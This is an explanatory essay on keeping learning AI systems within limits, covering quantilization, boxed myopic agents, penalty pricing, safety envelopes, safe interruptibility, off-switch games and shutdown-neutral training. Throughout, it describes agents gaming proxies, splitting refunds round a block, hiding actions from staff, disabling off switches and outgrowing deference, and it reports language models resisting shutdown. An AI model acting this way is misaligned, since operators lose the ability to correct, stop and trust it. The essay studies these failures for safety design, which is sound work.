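A satisficer can also meet its target by building a maximiser and leaving it running. It doesn't need to be able to rewrite itself to do this. An ordinary software agent could do something similar by starting a background job with no end condition, which would keep running after the agent's own task had ended properly.

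### Choosing at random from the best few

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does say how to choose among good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which she called quantilization. A *q*-quantilizer works in four steps:

1. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. This might reflect how likely a person would be to take it.
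2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a share *q* of the base probability.
4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With 1,000 equally likely plans and *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the best ten and picks each with probability 1/10. The base would have picked each with probability 1/1,000, so these ten have become 100 times likelier and the other 990 have dropped out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the general rule. If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*. Multiply both sides by the cost of each action, add them up, and the result is Taylor's bound:

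expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base

The bound holds for any measure of harm that is never negative, including harms nobody has thought of. That is an advantage over the paperclip machine, whose operator had to assign a weight to each resource. If one in a million of the base's actions is catastrophic, a 0.01-quantilizer takes such an action in at most 1 decision in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1 per cent, but an operator with a bad proxy should expect that.

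A smaller *q* gives better scores but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the base's actions score 0.50 on average, its top 10 per cent score 0.80 and its top 1 per cent 0.90, and its hidden losses average 0.01 per action. After subtracting the largest possible hidden loss, 0.01/*q*, the guaranteed score is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49 for plain imitation of the base (*q* = 1), 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for *q* = 0.1, and 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10 for *q* = 0.01. An intermediate *q* is best in this example, but Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that plain imitation is best for many objectives, because the score rises too slowly to make up for the extra risk.

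The guarantee also requires hidden errors to be mainly in one direction. A quantilizer can't take an action much more often than the base does, but it can drop one that the base takes nearly every time. If the dropped action had some unmeasured benefit, the system loses it, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if such benefits have no upper limit. Carey proves that when errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

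### Where does the base distribution come from?

Taylor and colleagues see finding a suitable base as the main difficulty. A random action from the base has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1 per cent has to be likely to solve the task. Human behaviour may meet the first requirement but fail the second on problems that people can't solve.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the counting argument of Turner and colleagues to quantilizers with a uniform base, which treats all outcomes as equally likely. Under the paper's conditions, these quantilizers also favour one set of outcomes over another for most utility functions. Choosing at random in the last step therefore gives little protection by itself, and any safety a quantilizer has must come from a base that makes bad actions rare.

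MIRI's reply to Armstrong's worry also depends on the base distribution. Handing a task to a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantilizer will seldom do it if the base distribution gives that action a very low probability. If that probability is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer hands over the task at most once in 10,000 decisions. A base distribution drawn from the work of software engineers might be much less reassuring, since writing optimisers is part of their job.

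In practice an operator would have to learn the base from examples, which creates another weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related safeguard, which lets a system pursue reward as long as its behaviour stays close to an imitation of some trusted policy. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that changes if the two are swapped. Training can make the imitation likely to do whatever the trusted policy does, but it doesn't ensure that the trusted policy would do everything the imitation might do.

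For example, suppose a trusted clerk never refunds 5,000 dollars, and a model trained on her records gives such a refund a probability of one in a million. The imitation is almost perfect by the usual measure. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as likely as its base does, so it would never issue the refund if its base were the clerk, but it could do so up to once in 10,000 decisions if its base were the imitation.

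### Many decisions, and a base that learns from its own output

The bound of 1 in 10,000 applies to a single decision. Over 10,000 decisions, the operator can expect up to one catastrophe. If the decisions are independent and each is at the limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the base. To get back to 1 per cent with the same *q*, the operator would need a base that goes wrong once in 100 million decisions, and hardly any record of human behaviour is long enough to confirm that rate.

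A quantilizer can increase the risk of harm even more when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, and the base takes each with probability 1 in 1,000, so it takes both about once in a million times. If the quantilizer makes each decision separately, it can take each action with probability 1/10 and both with probability 1/100, which is 10,000 times the base rate, because the factor of 1/*q* (here 100) applies at every step. This may be part of what MIRI means when it reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extended the method to Markov decision processes and gave an algorithm that computes the policy in a reasonable time. Her version assumes cost independence, which is especially open to doubt when harms build up over several steps.

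So far the base has stayed fixed. In an adaptive system the operator may refit it to recent behaviour, and recent behaviour is the quantilizer's own output. The consequence is a derivation from Taylor's theorem and not an experimental finding. If the refit is exact, the first round's *Q*₁ becomes the base for the second, so *Q*₂(*a*) ≤ *Q*₁(*a*)/*q* ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*². After *k* rounds of selection the bound is

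*Q*ₖ(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*ᵏ

With *q* = 0.01 and an original catastrophe rate of one in a million, it develops like this:

| Round | Largest factor over the original base | Largest chance of catastrophe per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

By the third round the bound allows a catastrophe at every decision, so the guarantee is worthless. This worst case can happen if the ranking of actions stays the same and the catastrophic actions score highest. Taking the top 1 per cent three times in succession then selects the top millionth of the original distribution, so the third version takes only catastrophic actions. Because *q* stays at 0.01 throughout, an auditor who checked only that setting would find nothing wrong. A milder *q* of 0.1 gets to the same point in six rounds.

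Mixing in the original data preserves the guarantee indefinitely only if the system's own output makes up less than a share *q* of the data for each refit. At *q* = 0.01, if half the data comes from the original base and half from the latest quantilizer, the factor still grows about fiftyfold per round. If the quantilizer's share is 0.5 per cent, the factor levels off at about 200. The simplest remedy is never to refit the base, but then the system can't learn new ways of working from its own successes, and operators often want an adaptive system for that ability.

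The refund agent could have this problem even if nobody set out to build a quantilizer. If the shop keeps the best-rated tenth of each week's conversations and trains the next version to imitate them, it is applying roughly the same procedure with *q* = 0.1. The figure of six rounds is only a guide, because retraining doesn't copy its examples exactly and an agent's mix of conversations also changes for other reasons.

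### How quantilizers did in three games

Carey tried the method on altered versions of three standard test problems for reinforcement learning. In each, he gave the agents a proxy and measured their true performance separately. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and has to reach a finish line at the top of the right-hand one. The proxy was how far right the car had moved. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to travel forwards, and the proxy was how far it leaned forwards. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the ordinary game score, and the true measure subtracted a penalty for a known trick, trapping the ball between two bumpers so that it bounces there indefinitely.

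Carey had 901 recordings of people playing Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. He trained an imitator on all of them, quantilizers on those with the best proxy scores, and a third kind of agent to maximise the proxy.

The maximisers gamed every proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going on to the finish line, the robot leaned forwards and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on true performance in all three games. On Hopper, the strictest quantilizer (*q* = 0.01) also did substantially better than imitation, but the looser ones hardly improved on it. On the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

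The theory also wrongly predicted that the guarantee would help most in Video Pinball, because it is the only one of the three games in which the hidden error runs in one direction. Lack of data may be one reason it didn't, since the top 1 per cent of 380 recordings is only about four recordings. Carey also notes that the trained networks only approximate a true quantilizer. Given the small networks and five training runs per setting, the results are good evidence that maximising a bad proxy goes wrong, but weak evidence for choosing quantilization over plain imitation. Because the recordings stayed fixed, the results also don't test what happens when a system learns from its own output.

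### Aiming at a target

The paperclip machine keeps counting because greater certainty raises its expected score. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a kind of goal that doesn't reward certainty in this way. In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. If the target is 1,000 paperclips and the machine's expected count is 1,000, it has met its goal, and a recount that only made it more certain would add nothing.

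Such a goal is too loose on its own, because an even chance of no paperclips or 2,000 also has an expected value of 1,000. The operator could penalize the spread of possible results, but then the machine would again benefit from reducing its uncertainty and would go back to counting. The operator would therefore also need to penalize the extra counting or set a level of spread below which the penalty no longer applies.

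Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. An AI that values money by its square root, for instance, would take 40 dollars for certain (worth about 6.3 to it) over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing (worth 5). Diminishing value doesn't by itself make an AI stop, because the next dollar is always worth something. Forethought's aim is to let people pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, since a risk-averse one would often prefer a good chance of a modest payment to a small chance of a successful rebellion. That could make an AI safer to deal with even if it never had enough.

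A *homeostatic* objective counts both too much and too little of something as failure, as a thermostat does with temperature. If an operator tells a language-model agent to hold a warehouse's stock at 100 units, the operator can't assume it will comply, and a short trial won't settle the question. If the stock starts at 20, an agent that holds it at 100 and one that maximises it will both place orders, and they will behave differently only after the stock reaches 100. A useful test has to continue long past that point and distinguish clumsy control, in which the stock swings above and below 100, from a steady climb above it.

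### Ending the objective with the episode

An operator can also limit the time over which the objective counts. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) developed an extreme version, Boxed Myopic AI, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and every remaining step earns zero reward. The episode also has a time limit.

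The system chooses actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the episode's rewards are final before the operator leaves the room. Power over the outside world therefore can't raise that reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to instrumental convergence.

A system can still have a strong incentive to act within its limits. If a paperclip machine gets its final score at five o'clock, it gains nothing by recounting the paperclips at six, but until five it has a strong incentive to recount them as often as it can. A boxed system likewise has a strong incentive to influence the operator in the room.

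The physical setup also isn't enough by itself, because the system acts on its model of what determines its reward, and that model might be wrong. It could model its reward as whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, rather than the number the operator typed. Both models fit the evidence equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Under the wrong model, tricking the operator into having someone alter the memory later would appear worthwhile.

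To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues make the system favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events can change the current reward has to keep track of those events while the episode is running. A model in which they can't may leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. The safety proof rests on two main assumptions:

- The true environment is among the models the system considers. (The proofs about its performance also need the human mentor's way of acting to be among the possibilities.)
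- Any sufficiently accurate model that makes the wrong connection uses more memory than the true one.

The first assumption forces the system to consider an enormous range of models, including one of the whole world, which makes the algorithm impossible to run. The evidence for the second assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues found that agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks used more memory in larger environments, but they offer this only as a proof of concept.

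Given these assumptions, they prove that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor whose choices it sometimes follows, and that it consults the mentor less and less. They also prove that with a severe enough penalty on memory, the system will very probably reach a point after which it never again plans with a model that makes the wrong connection. The theorem doesn't give a date for that point. For the time before it, they argue only informally that the system should learn early on that an open door means no more reward, well before it has learned enough about the world outside to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but an operator would be relying on it when the system's beliefs are least accurate.

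The design also makes the system much less useful, because the operator can reward only what someone can judge before leaving the room. A system asked to propose a cancer treatment earns its reward for a convincing proposal, whether or not the treatment would work. Cohen and colleagues accept this and suggest that operators use later episodes to ask for the best case against an earlier proposal. They consider such deception tolerable because operators can discover the error and try again. They worry more that the system might threaten harm outside the room unless it got a high reward, but argue that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. Both answers rely heavily on the operator's judgement, which the system has an incentive to influence during every episode.

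The refund agent could not do its job under these conditions, because its refunds have to take effect outside the room. Customers also rate the agent after they know whether they will get the money, so paying out is one of the surest ways to earn a good rating. Even if the agent's objective ended with each conversation, the shop would still be rewarding it for giving away the shop's money.

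## How can learning weaken a limit that the operator built in?

The shop could offset that reward by deducting points whenever the agent pays out more than 50 dollars. It could also have the payment software block such payments, let staff take over a conversation, or build an agent that leaves doubtful cases to them. Each of these limits can weaken even if the shop changes no rules or settings. As the agent learns, it may gain more from a breach, find a permitted route to the same result, learn to keep staff from stepping in, or become too sure of its own judgement to leave doubtful cases to them.

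### A penalty works as a price

Suppose each refund above 50 dollars loses the agent 10 points as a penalty and gains it 4 through better ratings. A breach leaves the agent 6 points worse off, so it complies. Over some months of retraining, it learns to identify the customers whose ratings respond most to generosity. A breach with these customers gains 12 points while the penalty is still 10, so the agent comes out 2 points ahead and stops complying with the limit for them. If the shop's fixed test includes such customers, *p*ₜ (the chance that version *t* keeps to the limit) falls, so the limit has eroded.

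The agent can also learn to reduce its average penalty for a breach. If the shop detects only 30 per cent of breaches, the average penalty is 3 points per breach, which is less than the original gain of 4. An agent that learns which breaches go unnoticed will therefore stop complying even if it gets no better at raising ratings.

One remedy is to let the price adjust. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second running total, the cost, to the usual model of states, actions and rewards, and sets a budget *d* for it. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is at most *d*. A common way to solve this problem turns the constraint back into a price, the multiplier λ, and trains the agent on reward minus λ times cost. After each round the software updates the price:

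λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − *d*))

Here η sets how fast the price moves. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the agent can gain 12 points by breaching the limit in 5 per cent of conversations, and the shop's budget allows a breach in 1 per cent of all conversations. The price starts at 10 and η is 20. At first the agent breaches the limit whenever it can gain from doing so, so the price rises by 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 a round and reaches 12.4 after three rounds. The agent then complies, and the price falls by 0.2 a round until it drops below 12 and the breaches resume. From then on the agent breaches the limit in one round out of five, which averages exactly 1 per cent of conversations. Real training changes an agent more gradually, so the price would swing less, but the agent would still breach the limit as often as the budget allows.

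The penalty also has to rise faster than the agent's gain. In this example it can rise by at most 0.8 a round, so if learning raises the gain by 1 point a round, the penalty never catches up. A larger η would help but would cause wider swings. The penalty rises only after the shop detects breaches, so each increase costs the shop real refunds unless it can measure breaches in a simulation.

The multiplier gives the operator a useful warning. Once training has settled, it roughly equals the extra reward the agent would get if the operator loosened the budget by one unit. If the multiplier climbs from 4 to 12 over a year, the agent would gain about three times as much from that extra unit as before, even if the breach rate has stayed at 1 per cent throughout.

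A limit on average cost also permits rare large breaches. If the shop allows an average overpayment of 1 dollar per conversation, the agent can overpay by 10,000 dollars in a week of 10,000 conversations. It could overpay 1,000 customers by 10 dollars each, or a single customer by 10,000 dollars. The shop could instead limit the average overpayment in the worst 1 per cent of conversations, but the estimate would then rest on only 100 of the week's conversations, which would probably not include a disaster that happens once in a million.

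### Barriers that the agent can go around

If a breach must never happen, the shop needs a barrier that works no matter how much the agent would gain from it. For example, the payment software can refuse every refund above 50 dollars, however much a larger one would raise ratings. The agent can still pay out 100 dollars as two refunds of 50, which costs the shop money without lowering *p*ₜ.

Learning makes an agent more likely to get around a blocked action, because training rewards any permitted sequence of actions that has the same effect. Operators usually check single actions, but ten permitted actions make 100,000 possible sequences of five. An unskilled agent may never find the sequences that get around the block.

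Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, compares several kinds of barrier that leave a learning system free to act inside them. His reason is that people could catch many of the failures of machine learning, but operators use it largely because it is faster than people, and they lose that advantage if someone has to approve each decision. The barriers differ mainly in how much the operator has to know beforehand.

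A provable *safety envelope* requires the most knowledge. Manheim's example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars. A car may learn any driving policy that keeps its position and speed relative to other cars within set limits. For instance, it must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If all the cars follow the rules, they will provably never collide.

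The proof depends on knowing how the cars move. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed. The front car can stop in 50 metres and the rear car needs 90, including reaction time, so the gap must be at least 40 metres. If worn brakes increase the rear car's stopping distance to 115 metres, keeping a 40-metre gap will no longer prevent a collision. Nobody has an equally exact account of how customers respond to refunds.

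A *circuit breaker* requires much less of the operator, who only has to choose a quantity that rises when something goes wrong and a level at which to stop. Financial markets use circuit breakers to limit how far a price can move. Manheim considers the assurance correspondingly weak, and points out that markets still suffer from failures such as momentum ignition, in which trading algorithms set off a price movement for others to follow. In the shop, a circuit breaker might halt all refunds once they reach 5,000 dollars in an hour, which would catch a burst of repeated 50-dollar refunds. But if the agent loses good ratings when a halt occurs, it could learn to keep refunds at 4,900 dollars an hour, or nearly 118,000 dollars a day.

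Manheim proposes a compromise, the *dynamic safety envelope*, in which software watches for changes in the system's surroundings and people adjust the limits at their own pace. In his example, a system bans accounts for spreading propaganda and learns from live data, so an attacker could post messages designed to teach it to ban innocent accounts. Software that detects a sudden change in the data could halt the system for review or keep the suspicious data out of training. Reviewers could then check whether other data sources show the same change, which would suggest a general trend rather than an attack. A regulator or an industry body could run the envelope instead of the operator.

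This requires a record of normal data, but an adaptive system changes its own data, as the refund agent does by attracting different customers. The software may then be unable to determine whether the customers or the agent changed first. Manheim knew of no existing system of this kind in 2018 and called his proposal essentially a stopgap.

Each way of closing the gap has a drawback. If the shop allows each customer only one refund a month, the agent can no longer split payments, but a customer who received two broken kettles gets money for only one. Sending such cases to staff solves that problem but takes up their time.

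### When interruptions become training data

Staff could also watch the agent and take over when it is about to overpay. If the shop retrains the agent on all of its conversations, the training data will include those takeovers. Customers who don't get their money leave poor ratings, so the agent learns to avoid whatever came before the takeover. It might learn to stop overpaying, but it might equally learn to stop mentioning the amount before paying it.

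*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because the operator cares more about the outdoor work. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, this lowers the average reward for outdoor work from 1 to 0.5. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although the operator never intended the shutdowns to discourage outdoor work. In other cases, an agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

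Deleting the interrupted episodes doesn't solve this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is also likely to introduce a bias. If staff stop 90 out of 100 overpayments and the shop deletes those conversations, the only overpayments left in the data are the ten that went through, mostly to happy customers.

Their solution has two parts. The first is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. When the operator presses the button, the agent follows a different policy, such as "stop moving", and records the resulting actions as its own. The second is to make the agent learn from those actions in a way that keeps it *safely interruptible*, meaning that interruptions during learning don't change what it eventually learns to do when left alone. More exactly, its ordinary policy must approach the best policy for a world in which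 nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Some standard algorithms already have this property. *Q-learning* keeps a table *Q* with an estimate, for each action in each state, of the total reward that will follow. After each step it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × (the highest *Q* value available in the next state)

where γ is the discount rate. *Sarsa* is almost the same, but it moves the estimate towards

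reward + γ × (the *Q* value of the action the agent actually takes next)

If the operator forces the next action, Sarsa includes that action's low value in its estimate for the previous step. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with an agent that has two states and a discount rate of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay put and earn 0.9 a step, which is worth 1.8 in total. It can also move to the second state and earn 1 a step, which is worth 2 in total. In the second state, however, the operator can force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the operator does so at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first state, where it can't be interrupted, whereas Q-learning still learns to move. A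 small change fixes Sarsa, which has to update its table using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced.

The guarantee depends on correct records. If a worker carries the warehouse robot indoors but its log still records the action as "carry box", even Q-learning will estimate that carrying boxes fails half the time.

Safe interruptibility also makes the button less reliable. If the operator always interrupted the agent in certain situations, the agent could never learn what would have happened next, so Orseau and Armstrong let it ignore some interruptions. In one of their schedules, the chance that the agent obeys a press is 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times it has visited that state and *c* is a constant of at most 1. With *c* = 1, the agent has a one in ten chance of ignoring a press on its hundredth visit and a one in a hundred chance on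 its ten-thousandth. Setting *c* to 0.01 makes the button 99 per cent reliable from the first visit, but the agent then explores those situations a hundredth as often as it would with *c* = 1.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states, all of which the agent can keep revisiting. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that learns to do well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but it shows that a sufficiently intelligent learner need not come to resist interruption. They leave open whether all algorithms can have the property, and mention policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind. Many of these methods score an action by what actually followed it, as Sarsa does,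 so the operator can't rely on the guarantee for the refund agent.

An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again also can't prepare for an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that the operator stops at two o'clock every night. The agent should finish or secure its work beforehand, but they think getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

### Deference that wears off

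Another approach is to give the agent its own reason to accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and let her decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a game of incomplete information, because the human knows the action's value and the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

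If the human always decides correctly, deferring to her is never worse for the robot than its other options. She allows good actions and blocks bad ones, so her decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human's choice were as unrelated to the action's value as a lightning strike on the robot, the robot would have no reason to prefer deferring.

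Human error changes the result. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the human decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 on average, where *p* is the robot's confidence that the action is good. Deferring is worth 10*p* − 1 on average, because the human lets through 90 per cent of good actions and 10 per cent of bad ones.

| Robot's confidence | Value of acting | Value of deferring |
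|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 8 | 8 |
| 95% | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 |

The robot stops deferring to the human when it is 90 per cent confident that the action is good, because at that point it rates its own judgement as more reliable than the human's. Its confidence can rise quickly. If it starts at 60 per cent and two independent sources, each right 80 per cent of the time, indicate that the action is good, it reaches 86 per cent after the first signal and 96 per cent after the second. The off switch still works and the robot's goal hasn't changed, but the robot now has a reason to bypass the human.

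This can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. And if the robot's 95 per cent is accurate, it is a better judge than the human. The danger is that the robot's confidence may be unjustified. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which programmers' errors in the set of possible reward functions remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) If the programmers leave out the possibility that an action is harmful, the robot assigns it zero probability, and no evidence can raise that. When the human presses the switch, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Carey argues for systems that obey under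 weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people have verified.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of *fully updated deference*, applies even without a programming error. An AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to find out, but once it has learned all it can from watching them, it has no further reason to defer. Its deference also depends on what it is unsure about. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. Such an AI might listen to people about the colour and still ignore a request to stop.

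Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot in their model can learn about the objective only from whether the human presses the off switch. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

Defenders of the approach reply that if an AI has learned people's preferences correctly, it does no harm by ceasing to defer, because a correction could only make things worse by people's own standards. They also think it is unreasonable to want a rational learner to keep deferring on a question it has already settled. Both replies assume that the AI learned the right preferences. But operators want an off switch mainly for cases where it learned the wrong ones, and Carey's examples show how that can happen.

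Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, defends deference on the different ground that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, especially if people can express how worried they are. In the example above, a robot that is 95 per cent confident drops to 68 per cent when a human who errs 10 per cent of the time tells it to stop. Acting is still worth about 3.6, so it carries on. If it believes that people are wrong in only 1 per cent of urgent requests, its confidence drops to 16 per cent and it stops. It would also stop at 68 per cent if the bad outcome were a catastrophe worth −1,000. Thorstad is right that an emphatic request can restore deference, provided that the robot gives enough weight to the harm and has learned to treat such requests as strong evidence. He thinks that sceptics need to show why a capable system would fail to meet either condition.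 It is already doubtful that a system trained on a proxy, such as customer ratings, would give enough weight to the harm.

Thorstad also discusses experiments on language models. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models, including GPT-5, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. This supports Thorstad's view that clear requests and reasons matter, but the models had conflicting instructions to finish a task, so it is weak evidence about what happens when a system grows confident through learning.

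An operator could keep the robot deferring by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In the +10 or −10 example, a robot that is rightly 95 per cent confident loses 0.5 by deferring. If it is that confident but right only 60 per cent of the time, deferring gains 3. Forcing it to defer is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it is overconfident in this way is more than one in seven. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. In an adaptive system, the operator would also have to keep adding doubt as data accumulates, and so give up some of the benefit of learning.

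### Agents that don't mind how long they run

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty about what people want. He suggests training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens in a run until shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good ten-minute run to a bad ten-minute run, but has no preference between a ten-minute run and an hour-long one.

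Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions imply a rule for uncertain situations that he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up how well an option would do at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose that leaving the off switch alone scores 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one, and that both are equally likely. Blocking the switch takes some effort, so the scores fall to 3 and 9, but the chance of a long run rises to 90 per cent. An ordinary maximiser compares the expected scores, 7 and 8.4, and blocks the switch. A neutral agent compares 4 + 10 with 3 + 9 and leaves the switch alone. The protection depends on blocking taking some effort, because otherwise the two sums would be equal.

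Thornley and his collaborators train such agents with a reward function called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent repeats the same task many times and earns less for a run length it has already chosen often. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then working as well as it can for that length. The researchers first tested DReST in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, using simple agents that collect coins in a small grid.

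In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks and to grids that the agents hadn't seen in training. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown, so an agent can choose how long its run lasts. *Usefulness* is the share of available coins that an agent collects, given the run length it chose. *Neutrality* measures how random that choice is, with a maximum of 1 when there are two lengths. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 on both measures with each of two training algorithms. Their usefulness was 11 per cent higher than that of ordinarily trained agents with one algorithm and 18 per cent higher with the other, perhaps because random choices kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

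A later revision of that work trained two language models and then gave them a harder test, in which they could delay shutdown only by accepting a worse score at every run length. Delaying still raised their overall expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would delay shutdown but a neutral agent wouldn't.

| Model | Probability of choosing the longer run, before and after training | Probability of paying to delay shutdown, before and after training |
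|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.995 → 0.487 | 0.62 → 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.789 → 0.502 | 0.42 → 0.23 |

The harder test is more informative because the models had not trained on choices of that kind. Training roughly halved the probability of paying to delay shutdown, but 0.23 would be far too high for a safeguard people depended on. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every run length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid any option that involved delaying shutdown. The models were also choosing from lists of options in a prompt, which is very different from operating a payment system.

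Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent passes up longer runs even when they would do more good. In one of Cullen and colleagues' grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run or one worth 4 in a long run. An ordinary agent always takes the 4, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the long-run coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51, yet both agents would get a perfect score for usefulness, because that measure takes the run length as given. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley argues that agents following Neutrality+ can still be useful in the everyday sense, and the team plans to test this.

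These experiments measured the agents at the end of DReST training, so they don't show whether neutrality would survive further learning. If the shop trained its agent this way and then returned to weekly retraining on customer ratings, longer conversations might get better ratings, and the agent might gradually come to prefer them again. To prevent that, the shop would have to use DReST in every round. The method needs repeated runs from the same starting point, 32 in these experiments. No real customer will have the same conversation 32 times, so the shop would have to train on simulated conversations.

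## How can a series of approved updates break a limit that no single update breaks?

An operator who doubts that a limit will survive retraining can test each new version before putting it into service. Suppose the shop accepts a new version of its refund agent if customers rate it higher and if *p*ₜ, the chance that it keeps to the 50-dollar limit in the fixed test conversations, is at most 0.005 lower than the previous version's. If each weekly version lowers *p*ₜ by the full 0.005, *p*ₜ falls from 0.999 to 0.899 in 20 weeks, even though every version passed an accurate test and nobody decided to relax the limit. Of the 2,000 customers a week who ask for more than 50 dollars, about 200 would then get it, compared with two at the start.

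The versions would probably use up much of the allowance, because overpaid customers give better ratings. This rule allows a loss of 0.005 every week, though an engineer who accepts that loss in return for a better agent may think of it as happening only once.

### Non-inferiority trials and bio-creep

Medical statisticians know this problem from drug testing. In a *non-inferiority trial*, researchers try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a chosen margin. They may accept a small loss because the new treatment is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Suppose the standard drug cures 80 per cent of patients and the margin is 10 percentage points. If the researchers estimate that the new drug's cure rate is between 8 points lower and 2 points higher than the standard drug's, the new drug passes, although it is probably a little worse.

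Running non-inferiority trials one after another can lead to *bio-creep*, in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials and treatments become less effective over time (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*).

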